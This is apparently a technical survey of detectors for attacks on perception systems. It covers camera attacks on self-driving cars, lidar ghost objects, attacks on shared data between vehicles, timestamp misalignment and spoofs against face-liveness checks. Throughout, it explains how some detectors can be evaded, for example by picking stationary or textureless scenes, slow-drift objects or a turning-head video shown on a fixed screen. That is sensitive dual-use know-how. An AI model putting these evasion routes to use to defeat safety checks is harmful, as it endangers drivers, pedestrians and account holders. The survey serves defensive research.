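An attacker who knows about the object rules has another option, which is to raise the local error so that a missing box no longer looks suspicious. Xu, Deng and colleagues tested attempts to raise the error over a whole frame. In one frame from KITTI, they had to displace more than 62% of the keypoints by 15 pixels before the computed error was affected. Optimised patches up to 96 pixels wide left the average error between 3.4 and 4.7. (For the largest patch, the paper lists an average of 4.69 and a maximum of 4.51, which cannot both be correct.)

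These tests are reassuring about the global rules but inconclusive for a single object, because a patch on the back of a van can cover most of the keypoints in the van's box. A screen with a moving picture would displace those keypoints directly. A printed repeating pattern might also work, by causing matches with the wrong copy of the pattern. *PhyScout* excludes large alterations from the attacks it considers, on the grounds that drivers would notice them.

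### Too little movement

Triangulation needs two viewpoints. Take a point X metres to the right and Z metres ahead, so that it appears at fX/Z from the image centre. If the camera moves b metres to the right, the point appears at f(X − b)/Z. The shift between the two images is

d = f × b / Z.

The program measures d and solves for Z. A small error δ in the measured shift changes the depth by about

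Z² × δ / (f × b).

With f = 1,000 and Z = 20 metres, moving the camera sideways by half a metre shifts the point by 25 pixels. A one-pixel error in that shift causes a depth error of 400/500 = 0.8 metres, which is good enough for most purposes. If the camera moves only 2 centimetres, the point shifts by one pixel and the formula gives an error of 20 metres, as large as the distance. A measured shift of two pixels would then put the point at 10 metres, and a measured shift of zero would put it infinitely far away. If the camera doesn't move at all (b = 0), the point doesn't shift whatever its depth, so its depth can't be determined.

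Driving forward produces much smaller shifts than moving sideways. If the camera advances by b, a point at depth Z that appears x pixels from the direction of travel moves outwards by x × b / (Z − b) pixels. For a point 100 pixels out and 20 metres away, half a metre of forward movement gives a shift of 2.6 pixels, about a tenth of the sideways figure. A point straight ahead, where the car in front usually is, doesn't shift at all. If that car is travelling at the same speed, its corners barely move whatever their position. Both detectors triangulate an object's points from two successive frames, so these shifts are often less than a pixel.

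The error can be low even when the estimated depth is badly wrong. If the camera has hardly moved since the last frame, a point's predicted position is almost exactly where the program last found it, whether its estimated depth is 10 metres or 100. A rule that treats low error as proof that an object is still there is therefore unreliable when the camera is nearly still, because almost any set of points would give a low error.

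Turning the camera on the spot doesn't help either, even though the whole image moves. If f is 1,000, rotating by one degree shifts a point near the image centre by about 17 pixels, whether the point is 5 metres away or 500, because Z cancels out of the formula. *Monocular Rotational Odometry with Incremental Rotation Averaging and Loop Closure* (Chng, Parra and colleagues, 2020) tested two mapping programs, ORB-SLAM2 and a close relative, on images from a phone turning on a motorised mount. In most runs the programs rejected the badly triangulated points, had too few points left in the map and stopped tracking. In others they kept some bad points and continued with the wrong scale. A drone hovering in place or a panning security camera has no parallax, while a car turning a corner keeps some because it also moves forward.

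*Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021) describes a program that stores points without enough parallax as if they were infinitely far away. Such points constrain the camera's rotation but not its position. A detector with only these points could still detect a false report of turning, but not one of sliding sideways.

Neither PhyScout nor its extension was tested for detection with a stationary camera. The 62% experiment used a KITTI frame showing a car waiting at a traffic light, but it measured how hard it is to disturb the error, and it used map points that the program already had. PhyScout's processor use fell when the simulated car stopped because it selected few new frames for mapping, which is indirect evidence that a stationary camera provides little new information. ORB-SLAM adds such a frame only if the camera has lost more than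 a tenth of the points in its reference frame, and a parked camera loses hardly any.

### Too little texture

Moving the camera doesn't help if there is nothing to track. Let g be the change in brightness from one pixel to the next horizontally, h the change vertically, and k the change at the same pixel from one frame to the next. If a small patch of surface moves by u pixels horizontally and v vertically without changing colour, then at every pixel, approximately,

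g × u + h × v + k = 0.

One pixel gives a single equation for two unknowns, so a program combines all the pixels in a small window. The least-squares solution satisfies

u × Σg² + v × Σgh = −Σgk and u × Σgh + v × Σh² = −Σhk.

On a blank wall, g and h are zero everywhere, so both equations become 0 = 0 and any movement fits. On a vertical edge, such as the side of a door, g is large but h is still zero. The first equation gives u, but the second is again 0 = 0, so the door could have slid up or down by any amount. On a slanted edge, the equations likewise give only the movement across the edge. At a corner, the brightness changes in two directions, and the equations have a single solution.

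The ring test for keypoints gives the same result. Around a pixel on a blank wall, no ring pixels differ enough from it. Next to a straight edge, at most about half the ring lies across the edge, so the pixel can't reach the required 12 differing pixels out of 16, though a pixel at the tip of a sharp corner can.

Mur-Artal and colleagues lower the brightness threshold in parts of the image with too few corners, and accept that some parts may have none. On a nearly blank surface, a detector with a lower threshold may mistake camera noise for corners. Noise doesn't recur in the same place, so PhyScout's stability rule should remove most of these false corners, leaving few or no points.

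Repeating textures cause a different failure, because a keypoint on one brick looks much like a keypoint on the next. *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (2025) uses a similar geometric error to judge whether generated videos show a consistent scene. It warns that repetitive textures or a lack of distinctive features can give an inconsistent video a low error or a consistent one a high error.

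PhyScout compares its car-to-bird attack to a fatal accident in which a Tesla mistook a white truck for the sky. The side of a white truck is mostly blank. Its wheels and outer corners would supply a few keypoints, but if the software never detected the truck, there was no box for it and neither object rule would have applied.

### What each rule outputs

The following results come from the rules themselves. Neither paper tested them.

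| Rule | Camera and scene still, plenty of detail | No keypoints in view |
|---|---|---|
| False motion | Works with map points from earlier movement | No error to compare with 40 |
| False position | Works with map points from earlier movement | No error to compare with 20 |
| Hidden object | Fires whenever a box disappears, or has no points | No error to compare with 20 |
| Changed class | Fires whenever a name changes, or has no points | No error to compare with 20 |

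The false-motion rule can still work when a car is stationary. A car stopped at a junction, for example, may still have map points from its approach. If false sensor data indicate that it is sliding sideways, the predicted points move and the real ones don't, so the rule detects the false motion. But a car that has just started up has no map points, and ORB-SLAM does not create its first map until it finds enough parallax.

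The object rules do worse because they depend on points from the last two frames. If the program requires parallax, it has no points inside the box. If it accepts points with poor depths, the error is close to zero and the rule reduces to raising an alarm when the object detector's output changes, which doesn't require three-dimensional geometry.

PhyScout's rule for invented obstacles also loses most of its evidence when the camera is still. Moving a map point along its line of sight from 50 metres to 10 changes its predicted image position only if the camera moves. If the camera moved half a metre sideways, the point would shift by 10 pixels at 50 metres and by 50 pixels at 10 metres. The matching step might still detect a discrepancy, because it searches for detail at a larger scale when a point is nearer.

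When a view has no keypoints, the mean error is zero divided by zero, and neither paper describes how the program handles this. If the program records the result as 0, the three rules that require a low error fire at every jump, missing box or changed name. If it records a very large number, the false-motion rule fires continuously. If it skips the frame, the detector raises no alarm, and an operator can't distinguish this from a clean result. A blank object in an otherwise detailed street disables only the object rules, which makes the failure easier to overlook.

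*PhyScout* acknowledges some of these conditions. It excludes heavy fog, very dim light, attacks on software, and attackers who cover a whole object with an untextured sticker. It also states that relying on a camera alone leaves a single point of failure, but it does not list standing still among its limits.

The dependence on one camera matters most when nothing moves. An attacker who feeds a still photograph into a stationary camera produces a sequence of frames with no geometric error. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) cites PhyScout as evidence that such checks work while laser and radar data are intact. But PhyScout calculates its error from camera images, so it needs intact camera data instead. The 2026 paper also recommends hardware that verifies each sensor's output before a detector uses it, which would protect against the injected photograph but not a printed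 patch.

### Possible remedies

A detector can create the missing parallax by moving the camera. To measure a depth of 20 metres to within 2 metres, with f = 1,000 and a one-pixel error, the camera has to move 0.2 metres sideways. A robot with a camera on a sliding mount could do that easily. A car can't move sideways, and for a point 100 pixels from the direction of travel it would have to move forward by about 2 metres, which may be impossible in a queue at a red light. Turning the camera produces no parallax, and moving it doesn't help with a blank wall, which has no corners to track.

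Active light works in both static and textureless scenes. A projector can cast a pattern of dots on a blank surface to supply the missing texture, and a sensor that measures depth with its own light needs no movement. However, active light has a limited range, and sunlight can wash out the pattern. Measured depths can also be trusted only if the path from the sensor to the detector is secure. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) studies attackers who insert false depths after the sensor, in a system that verifies a place from colour images and depth. A geometric detector kept working against increasingly accurate forgeries and fell to near chance only when every usable keypoint had its true position in space. A forger would need very good knowledge of the place to achieve this, which he could get for a public building by measuring it.

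A learned model can also estimate depth from a stationary camera. *CNN-SLAM* (2017) describes a mapping program that used such estimates to reconstruct a room from a camera that mostly rotated, on a recording where ORB-SLAM failed completely. But learned depth is a poor choice for an attack detector because it adds a model that an attacker could fool, which the geometric check avoids. Scratches on a lens can also cause errors in learned depth estimates.

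The easiest remedy is to add a third output, "cannot tell", to "attack" and "no attack". Mapping programs already have the tests needed to decide when to use it. *RD-VIO* (2023), a tracking program for phones, finds the single rotation that best aligns the keypoints of two frames, then measures the largest remaining angle between matching lines of sight. If that angle is below a threshold, the program tags the frame as pure rotation and postpones triangulation. A stationary camera passes the same test, with a rotation of zero. An attack detector could combine this test with a minimum number of matched keypoints, and apply both to each object's box as well as to the whole frame. It could then output "cannot tell" for a blank lorry while continuing to check the car's own motion.

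A detector that abstains can miss many attacks. *GSLAM* (2017) reports tests of ORB-SLAM on four phone videos that the researchers recorded while walking forward, which produces little parallax. Because the program did not start until it had enough parallax, it reconstructed 41.6%, 24.2% and 42.9% of the frames in three videos and failed on the fourth. If attacks were spread evenly, a detector that abstained on 60% of frames and caught 99% of attacks in the rest would catch about 40% of all attacks, but a paper that left out the abstentions could still report 99%.

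An attacker can also choose a place where the detector abstains, such as a junction where cars stop or a plain concrete underpass. Designers therefore have to decide how the wider system should respond to an abstention. Treating it as safe would give the attacker a reliable way to avoid detection, while treating it as an attack would raise an alarm at many red lights. A stationary car could delay its decision on a disputed object until it has moved far enough to check. A car entering fog at speed can't wait, so it would have to slow down or rely on another sensor.

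## Comparing several cameras, vehicles and laser scans

Two cameras half a metre apart record a scene from two positions at once, which provides the parallax that a single stationary camera lacks. An attacker who shines a laser into one lens must therefore also create a matching false image in the other camera, shifted by the right amount for the false object's supposed distance.

Attackers can sometimes fool a stereo pair, two cameras that measure distance from the shift between their images. DoubleStar, an earlier attack mentioned by He and colleagues, aims two strong lights at the cameras to create a false shift and so a false distance.

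A second view also adds little when the deception is a real object. A printed patch on the back of a van shifts correctly between the two images, as it does between frames from one moving camera. At 20 metres the two viewing angles differ by less than two degrees, and attackers design patches to work over a much wider range, so a patch that fools an object detector in one image will probably fool it in the other. A camera on an oncoming car would record the front of the van and not the patch.

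### Three cameras and two moments

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents AD², a detector for cars with left, centre and right cameras whose views overlap. It takes two images from each camera, the current one and one from a twentieth of a second earlier. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. Further layers combine these numbers across the three cameras, then across the two moments, and sort the current images into one of four classes.

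One class is for genuine images, and the other three are each for a different attack. The first attack imitates the blur from a shaken image stabiliser, the second adds ghost objects by slightly changing the pixels, and the third imitates electromagnetic interference, which leaves coloured strips across the picture. In the Carla simulator, constant blur cut one driving program's score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still cut it to 36.

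The researchers trained AD² on 11,210 labelled examples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It classified every test example correctly, with no false alarms among the 1,780 genuine ones. The actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or about two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second.

For comparison, Sahu and colleagues tried kernel PCA, which models how genuine images vary and flags those that don't fit. One version classified every blurred image correctly, but it labelled 99.3% of genuine images as electromagnetic interference, along with the ghost-object images, so its perfect detection rate for interference is meaningless. In a plot of the image features, the blurred images partly separate from the genuine ones, but images from the other two attacks overlap with the genuine ones.

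Labels probably account for much of this gap, because a network trained on coloured strips marked as an attack can learn to recognise coloured strips. For the same reason, its perfect score is weak evidence that it would detect a fourth kind of attack or an attacker who knows about the detector. The researchers did not consider such an attacker.

Comparing cameras may also have contributed little to the score. The attacks altered all three cameras' images at once, so AD² never had a clean view to compare with an altered one, and the main results don't include a single-camera version of AD².

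A builder without attack examples could adapt AdvIT, which checks video by predicting the current frame from an earlier one, to compare a left and a right camera. The check would use estimated depths to move the left image's pixels to where the right camera should record them, then compare the model's outputs on the predicted and real right images. Wrong depths would cause false alarms, as would anything only one camera can see.

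### A fault on one lens

A neighbouring camera with an undamaged lens should reveal the scratched lens that He and colleagues studied, because it would record a bright headlight without the streak that the scratch adds. This is a deduction from the optics rather than a measured result.

The distances would disagree as well. If the streak makes a vehicle 20 metres away appear 32% closer, the affected camera's depth model puts it at 13.6 metres. With cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the corners of a vehicle at that distance should shift by 37 pixels between the images, but they shift by only 25. At 100 metres, the same percentage error changes the expected shift only from 5 pixels to about 7, and a slightly misaligned camera could hide the difference.

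The vehicle must also be in both views, or the check has nothing to compare. Two cameras that each cover 60 degrees but point 45 degrees apart share a wedge of 15 degrees, a quarter of either view.

Raindrops and dirt also make streaks in one camera's image and not the other's, so a detector that flagged every such difference would raise false alarms on wet nights. With only two cameras, it also couldn't identify which one was wrong. Adding a third camera or a laser scanner could make that possible.

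The attacker in this study has unattended access to the car, for example while it is parked or being serviced, and could scratch both lenses. But the two streaks would have to give the same false distance as the headlight moves, which is a much harder design problem than the one the researchers solved.

### Ghost objects in laser scans

A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light, and each scan is a three-dimensional cloud of points. Unlike keypoint tracking, it works in static and textureless scenes, but an attacker can add false points to the scan by firing pulses at the scanner. With up to 200 false points, the attacker can make a nonexistent car appear a few metres ahead, which may cause the real car to brake hard.

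A ghost usually has no past. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used this fact in a detector called 3D-TC2:

1. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in the current scan.
2. A separate network, MotionNet, uses the previous 20 scans to predict a map of the current moment from above. It labels each cell of the map as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background.
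3. The check lays each box over the map and finds the commonest label inside it. If that label differs from the object detector's, it flags the object.

A ghost car that appears for the first time should cover cells that MotionNet labelled as background. The researchers added one fake object to each of 362 scans from nuScenes. 3D-TC2 flagged more than 98% of the fake cars that fooled the object detector. The researchers also report a recall of 91%, which they describe as a measure of how well the check identifies both spoofed and genuine objects.

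The stated speed of 41 scans a second applies only with PointPillars, the faster of the two object detectors used, and relies on running times taken from other papers. With SECOND, the slower detector, the same figures give about 18 scans a second.

Small fake objects were much harder to catch. 3D-TC2 caught 57% of fake pedestrians with PointPillars and 47% with SECOND. For fake cyclists, the rates were 95% and 46%. Even the 95% is doubtful, because MotionNet labelled at most 10% of the cells inside cyclists' boxes as "bike" on scans without attacks. A check that requires the most common label to match would also flag many genuine cyclists.

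Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, dispensed with boxes and tested the points themselves. Their detector estimates scene flow, the three-dimensional counterpart of optical flow, by fitting a small network to each pair of scans as they arrive. It looks for movements that minimise

L = L_chamfer + 2 × L_coherence.

The first term adds up the squared distance from each moved point to its nearest neighbour in the next scan, and from each point in that scan to its nearest moved point. On its own, this term could pull a real car's points towards a nearby ghost. The second term penalises differences in movement within a cluster of points, so the real car keeps its shape.

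ADoPT then moves ten past scans forward to the present and merges them with the new scan. It groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains a point from a past scan. Any large cluster that remains contains only points from the new scan, so it is suspicious.

Cho and colleagues also re-tested 3D-TC2. All the figures below are percentages, and false alarms are counted per scan.

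| | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fakes of up to 200 points** | | | |
| Genuine scans flagged | 20.7 | 19.6 | 4.5 |
| Fake cars flagged | 98.6 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Fake cyclists flagged | 95.0 | 45.8 | 98.3 |
| Fake pedestrians flagged | 56.9 | 47.5 | 95.2 |
| **Fakes of up to 64 points** | | | |
| Genuine scans flagged | 16.6 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| Fake cars flagged | 53.5 | 84.2 | 85.4 |

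ADoPT's clearest gains are on pedestrians and in reducing false alarms. Flagging 4.5% of genuine scans would still mean 27 false alarms a minute at ten scans a second.

The scene flow needs no labels, but the researchers chose the clustering settings based on how well they worked on attacked scans. They used one setting for fakes with many points and another for fakes with few. No one can know in advance which kind a car in service will face, and running both settings would produce the false alarms of both.

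Processing time is a more serious obstacle. ADoPT takes 2.1 seconds per scan, or 0.7 seconds in a less accurate version. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 7 metres in 0.7 seconds, and the ghost objects in these tests typically stood 5 to 8 metres ahead.

Most of the fakes ADoPT missed touched a real object and merged with its cluster. Cho and colleagues consider these fairly harmless because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. That is reasonable for a fake inside a parked car's outline, but less so for one that extends from the parked car into the lane.

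Both detectors also need a clear view of an object in recent scans. A child who runs out from behind a van is missing from those scans, as a spoofed object would be. You et al. recommend that the car act cautiously and avoid the possible collision. This is sensible, but it means an attacker can still use a spoofed object to make the car brake.

A ghost that stays in place for a second would also appear in earlier stored scans. Neither paper tested this, as all the attacks lasted one scan. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the points of each detected ghost before storing the scan, so that the ghost never appears in the stored data. That could work if the detector catches the ghost the first time it appears.

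### Vehicles that share their data

Nearby vehicles can supply a very different viewpoint. In collaborative perception, each vehicle sends others the features its network has extracted from camera or laser data, and the receiving vehicle merges them with its own. A digital signature can confirm which vehicle sent a message, but not that the contents are true, because an attacker may have taken control of a legitimate vehicle.

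The simplest check looks for conflicts between the merged result and what the receiving car detects alone. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to evade this check. The attacker's vehicle receives the victim's features and runs the shared model twice, first on those features alone and then on them combined with its own. Objects that appear only in the combined result show where the victim's view is poor. The attacker then alters the message it sends so that the errors fall mainly in those areas.

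Attackers can exploit shared perception because its main benefit is telling a car about objects it can't detect itself, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. The car therefore can't check whether the cyclist exists. Flagging every such report would lose that benefit, but accepting them all would let an attacker invent any object he liked.

GCP, the defence in the same paper, deals with this by weighting disagreements by location and adding a check over time. It pairs the boxes from the car's own data with those from the merged data, scores how badly each pair matches, and multiplies that score by the car's confidence in its own view of that place. A mismatch of 0.8 counts as 0.72 where confidence is 0.9, but only as 0.08 where it is 0.1.

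The weighting prevents honest vehicles from being flagged, but it gives almost no protection in poorly seen areas. GCP therefore traces each doubtful box back through earlier frames, five by default, and an auto-encoder trained on ordinary movements reconstructs the object's path. A large reconstruction error or a box with no matching history raises the sending vehicle's score.

To decide whom to accuse, GCP compares each vehicle's combined score L with a set S of scores from normal vehicles:

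p = (1 + number of scores in S that are at least L) / (1 + size of S).

A low p means that few normal vehicles score that high. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, then sets the cut-off to limit the expected share of accusations that are false. Tao and colleagues set this limit at 0.36 and call it conservative, though it allows more than a third of accusations to be false on average.

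They tested GCP on simulated traffic, with two malicious vehicles and a quarter of all messages altered. The results below are average precision, out of 100:

| Situation | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Shared data, no attack | 80.5 |
| The car's own data only | 64.1 |
| Blind-area attack, no defence | 54.8 |
| Blind-area attack, check in space only | 69.2 |
| Blind-area attack, check over time only | 66.0 |
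| Blind-area attack, both checks | 76.6 |

Without a defence, the car would do better to ignore its neighbours. An earlier defence, MADE, scored 64.0 under this attack, losing the whole benefit of sharing. Using both of GCP's checks recovered most of it. In a harder test with three malicious vehicles and half the messages altered, GCP scored about 70.

These scores measure how well the car finds objects, not how many malicious vehicles GCP caught. When nobody attacks, GCP scores 78.4, slightly below the 80.5 for undefended sharing, although the paper describes the two as matching.

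GCP has no stored frames from a vehicle that has just come into range, so it can apply only its spatial check. That check is weakest where the new vehicle's help matters most. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that a "slow-drift" attack, in which false objects move plausibly over a long period, could evade the temporal check.

### When the clocks disagree

All these comparisons assume that the measurements describe the same moment. If a car is turning at 20 degrees a second and one of its cameras runs 0.05 seconds late, the car turns one degree in that time, which shifts the late image by about 17 pixels. With cameras half a metre apart, an object 29 metres away shifts by the same amount between the two images even when they are taken together, so a stereo check would raise a false alarm or calculate the wrong distance.

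An attacker can cause such errors on purpose. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes how driving software pairs each camera image with the laser scan whose timestamp is closest, within a tolerance such as 0.1 seconds, without checking whether the contents match. An attacker with access to the car's internal network can make the software pair an image with a genuine scan from a different moment by disrupting the shared clock, forging timestamps or sending an old scan with a new timestamp.

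On KITTI, delaying the laser data by one frame cut a model's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. Delaying only the camera images had almost no effect, which suggests that the model relied mainly on the laser data. In a driving simulator, replayed scans caused one car to hit an oncoming truck and another to brake for a vehicle that had already passed.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that several earlier consistency checks would miss this attack. In a replayed scan, a car still moves like a car, so PercepGuard, which compares an object's class with its movement, would accept it. Objects also still appear near the things they are usually found with, so a context check like SCEME would accept it too. They did not run those detectors to test this.

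On nuScenes, a one-frame delay to the laser data alone cut another model's precision for cars from 88.8 to 30.5, and delaying the camera as well cut it to 9.6. If both sensors are delayed equally, their data match but are out of date. Comparing them can't reveal the delay without a trusted clock or another current measurement, such as the car's own motion.

The researchers also built a label-free detector for mismatches between camera images and laser scans. It converts both into comparable lists of numbers, then measures the similarity between each of the last three images and each of the last three scans. A one-class model learns the usual pattern of these nine similarities from attack-free driving.

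For constant delays, the AUC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. For delays that varied at random, it fell to 0.92 and 0.88, because some of the altered messages still lined up by chance. The paper gives no false positive rate at a working threshold. If nothing in the scene moves, an old scan looks the same as a new one, so the detector has no mismatch to measure.

With protected timestamps, the system would not have to infer a delay from the images. Shahriar and colleagues recommend signed timestamps from a hardware clock, and numbered messages so the receiver can recognise a replay. The signing has to happen in hardware the attacker can't control, because a compromised sensor unit could otherwise put a valid signature on a false time.

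## Telling a live face from a picture by shape, motion and pulse

The geometric problem is easier for a face-recognition camera than for a car, because the camera only has to check whether one object, usually less than a metre away, is flat. Photographs and replayed videos, which Ming and colleagues describe as the most common spoofs, are both shown on a flat sheet or screen. Within a metre, even a small sideways movement causes enough parallax to measure.

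### The flat-picture test

When a camera photographs a flat sheet from two positions, one pair of formulas converts the position (x, y) of any point in the first image into its position (x′, y′) in the second:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1) and y′ = (dx + ey + j) / (gx + hy + 1).

This projective mapping has eight constants, which are the same for every point on the sheet. Each matched point gives two equations, so four points determine all eight constants if no three lie on a line. A program can then predict where every other point should appear. The predictions hold for a flat photograph however the attacker moves or tilts it, but fail for a head because the nose, ears and chin don't lie on one plane.

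Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person's nose is 40 cm away and their ears are 50 cm away, and the nose appears halfway between the ears in the image. If the head moves 2 cm sideways, the nose shifts by 1,000 × 2/40 = 50 pixels and the ears by 40. When a flat picture of a face moves sideways, the shift changes evenly across the image, so if the ears shift by 40 pixels, the nose halfway between them must also shift by 40. The real nose shifts 10 pixels more. If the head moves only 1 mm, the shifts are 2.5 and 2 pixels, and measurement error can easily hide the half-pixel difference.

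Turning the head gives a clearer signal. If the same head turns 5 degrees about a vertical axis through the ears, the nose moves about 22 pixels one way and the ears move 1 to 3 pixels the other way.

A bent photograph is harder to classify. If a sheet 15 cm wide is bent into a half-cylinder, its middle is 4.8 cm closer to the camera than its edges. With the middle at 40 cm, a 2 cm movement shifts the middle by 50 pixels and the edges by about 45, so a test for flatness alone could accept the sheet as a head. But the sheet is still straight from top to bottom, so the forehead, nose and chin in the picture all shift by the same amount, whereas a real nose that sticks out by 2 cm shifts more than 2 pixels farther than the skin around it.

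*A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Pooshideh, 2022) describes another version of the test, by De Marsico and co-workers. It tracks five points on the face and computes cross-ratios, combinations of the points' positions that stay constant in every view of a flat surface. If the cross-ratios change as the user moves, the face isn't flat. The builder still has to decide how much change to attribute to measurement error.

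### Early systems based on optical flow

Kollreider, Fronthaler and Bigun (2009), in *Non-intrusive liveness detection by face images*, compared the movement of a few parts of the face instead of fitting a mapping. Their program finds the ears and the centre of the face, estimates the optical flow in each area from as few as three frames, and compares the speeds and directions to produce a liveness score between 0 and 1. It relies on the small head turns that people make unintentionally.

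*An Overview of Face Liveness Detection* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) describes a test on 200 live sequences cut from videos of 100 people turning their heads. To imitate photographs, the researchers took the last frame of each person's video and digitally shifted it, once horizontally and once vertically.

The score can take five values, so the choice of the lowest acceptable score determines both kinds of error:

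| Lowest acceptable score | Photographs accepted, out of 200 | Live faces rejected, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 | none |
| 0.5 | 3 | none |
| 0.75 | none | 38 |
| 1 | none | 158 |

A threshold of 0.5 accepts 1.5% of the photographs and rejects no live faces. Raising it to 0.75 rejects the remaining three photographs but also 19% of live faces. *Motion-Based Counter-Measures to Photo Attacks in Face Recognition* (Anjos, Chakka and Marcel, 2013) reports that the researchers chose the threshold after the fact, so labelled spoofs influenced it. The labels probably mattered little, because no live face scored below 0.5 and a builder with only live faces could have picked the same value.

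The test was easy. An image shifted by computer moves perfectly evenly, unlike a photograph in a shaking hand. The live people were turning their heads, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on people who simply look at the camera. Glasses and moustaches also lowered the scores of live faces.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2009) used the flow across the whole face. Their program uses the measured flow to estimate the flow a flat surface would have produced, then scores the difference between the two. They found that a flat surface and a head produce similar flow when they move sideways, move forwards or rotate while facing the camera, but clearly different flow when they turn to one side.

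Bao's group ran three sets of tests, according to Chakraborty and Das: 100 printed faces that were moved and rotated, the same 100 prints folded and curled, and ten people who each made head movements ten times. Anjos and colleagues give the overall accuracy as 90%. Bao's group did not report how many photographs the detector accepted, so it could have done poorly on the bent prints despite that overall figure. The group did report the success rate for each set at different thresholds, but choosing a threshold from those results uses labelled spoofs.

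Anjos and colleagues then re-tested both methods on more realistic videos. They recorded 50 people looking at a laptop as they would when logging in, and made 600 attack videos with prints, a phone and a tablet. Someone held the photograph in half of the attack videos, and it sat on a fixed support in the rest. The researchers concluded that both methods failed, even after tuning them on labelled spoofs.

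Low resolution may be part of the reason. The frames were 320 pixels wide, and if the camera covered 60 degrees, its focal length was about 277 pixels. If a head moved 1 mm at the distances used above, the nose would then move 0.14 pixels more than the ears in the image.

Anjos's group instead proposed a detector that compares the movement of the face with that of the background. If a photograph fills the view and the hand holding it shakes, the printed face and background move together, whereas a live head moves independently of the wall behind it. The detector's equal error rate, measured at the threshold where it accepts spoofs at the same rate as it rejects live faces, was 1.52%. The researchers set the threshold with labelled spoofs, all of them photographs. A fixed tablet playing a video of someone in front of a wall would probably pass, because the face in the video moves and the wall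 doesn't.

### Still subjects and fixed screens

If the subject and the camera both stay still, two successive images are identical, so a mapping that leaves every point in place fits a live head as well as a photograph. Kollreider's method divides one movement by another, so it would compute either zero divided by zero or a ratio of two noise values. A designer could reject anything that stays completely still for several seconds, and Anjos and colleagues expected photographs on a fixed support to be easier to detect for that reason. But an attacker could get past this rule by holding the photograph by hand.

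A screen showing a moving head is a more serious problem. Di Martino, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Liveness Detection Using Implicit 3D Features*, point out that a tablet showing a still face looks flat when the attacker turns it. If he keeps the tablet still and shows the face turning, the facial points move in the camera image as they would on a real head. He doesn't need a video of the victim, because he can animate a photograph with a generic 3D head model.

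A video of a turning head played on a screen fails the flatness test just as a live head would. A fixed projective mapping M converts each frame on the screen into the camera's image of it. If another projective mapping, G, converted one camera image into the next, as it would for a flat photograph, then M⁻¹GM would convert one displayed frame into the next, and it would also be projective. But no projective mapping converts one of these frames of a turning head into the next, so G can't exist.

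### Adding a second camera

Two cameras record the screen at the same instant, so a single mapping relates their images whatever the screen shows. The person also doesn't have to move.

Di Martino and colleagues tested this with two webcams 4 cm apart. Measuring depth in the usual way requires careful calibration of the cameras, and took 2.2 seconds per pair of images. Their faster method slides one image until the tips of the nose coincide, then estimates the remaining shift at each pixel as

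d ≈ (I_left − I_right) / (change in I_right from one pixel to the next),

where I is brightness. If the brightness rises by 5 levels per pixel and the two images differ by 10 levels, the shift is about 2 pixels. A photograph held parallel to the cameras has almost no remaining shift, while on a real face the shift grows towards the ears. Where brightness barely changes, the program sets the shift to zero, so smooth skin supplies little information.

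Di Martino's group collected 5,010 pairs of images from 17 people, about half of live faces and half of prints and screens. A small neural network trained on labelled spoofs classified 97.8% correctly, taking about 25 milliseconds per pair. The group split the images at random, so the same people could appear in both training and testing, which tends to inflate accuracy. A builder without spoofs could measure how far live faces depart from the best-fitting flat mapping and reject any input that departs less than almost all of them, but the group didn't test this.

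A second camera still accepts anything with the shape of a face, such as a good mask or a sculpted head.

### Controlling the light

Di Martino's group also detected shape with one camera and a lamp. Skin scatters light in all directions, and its brightness depends on how much light arrives, how much the skin reflects, and how directly the surface faces the lamp. The method takes one image in ordinary light, I_a, and one with the lamp on, I_f, and computes at each pixel

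(I_f − I_a) / I_a.

Suppose a lamp raises the brightness of a cheek from 100 to 130 and of a darker lip from 50 to 65. Dividing each increase by the original brightness gives 0.30 for both, because the division cancels the colour of the skin. If the ordinary light comes evenly from all directions, a side of the nose that slopes away from the lamp and catches half as much of its light has a value of 0.15. A flat photograph has nearly the same value everywhere, because the printed nose doesn't slope.

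A network classified 99.8% of 7,503 image pairs correctly. On people who weren't in the training images, its accuracy fell to 97.8%, about eleven times the error rate. The researchers also tested a simpler classifier on a phone and a laptop that they hadn't used in training. It detected all 58 spoofs and wrongly rejected one of 29 live faces. Both classifiers learned from labelled spoofs.

In these tests, the room lighting was 100 to 400 lux and the lamp added 20% to 50% to it, so the lamp contributed at most 200 lux. In daylight of 10,000 lux, the same lamp would add at most 2%, and camera noise could hide the pattern. Di Martino and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate three-dimensional replica of a face could pass.

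An attacker could also prepare a video that brightens at the right moment. To counter this, the researchers propose lamps on both sides that flash in a random order. A classifier trained only on live faces, labeled by the direction of the light, could distinguish left flashes from right ones in 99.5% of cases. With four flashes, a video prepared in advance would match the order one time in 16.

*Face Flashing* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) made the light harder to imitate. A phone's screen flashes random colours, some with a strip of a different colour, and its camera records the reflection from the face. Screens and cameras both work through an image line by line, so the strip's reflection should appear in a predictable part of the camera image. If an attacker has to read the colours and then display a matching face, the reflection arrives late and appears in the wrong part. With a screen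 that refreshes 60 times a second, the attacker has about two milliseconds to respond.

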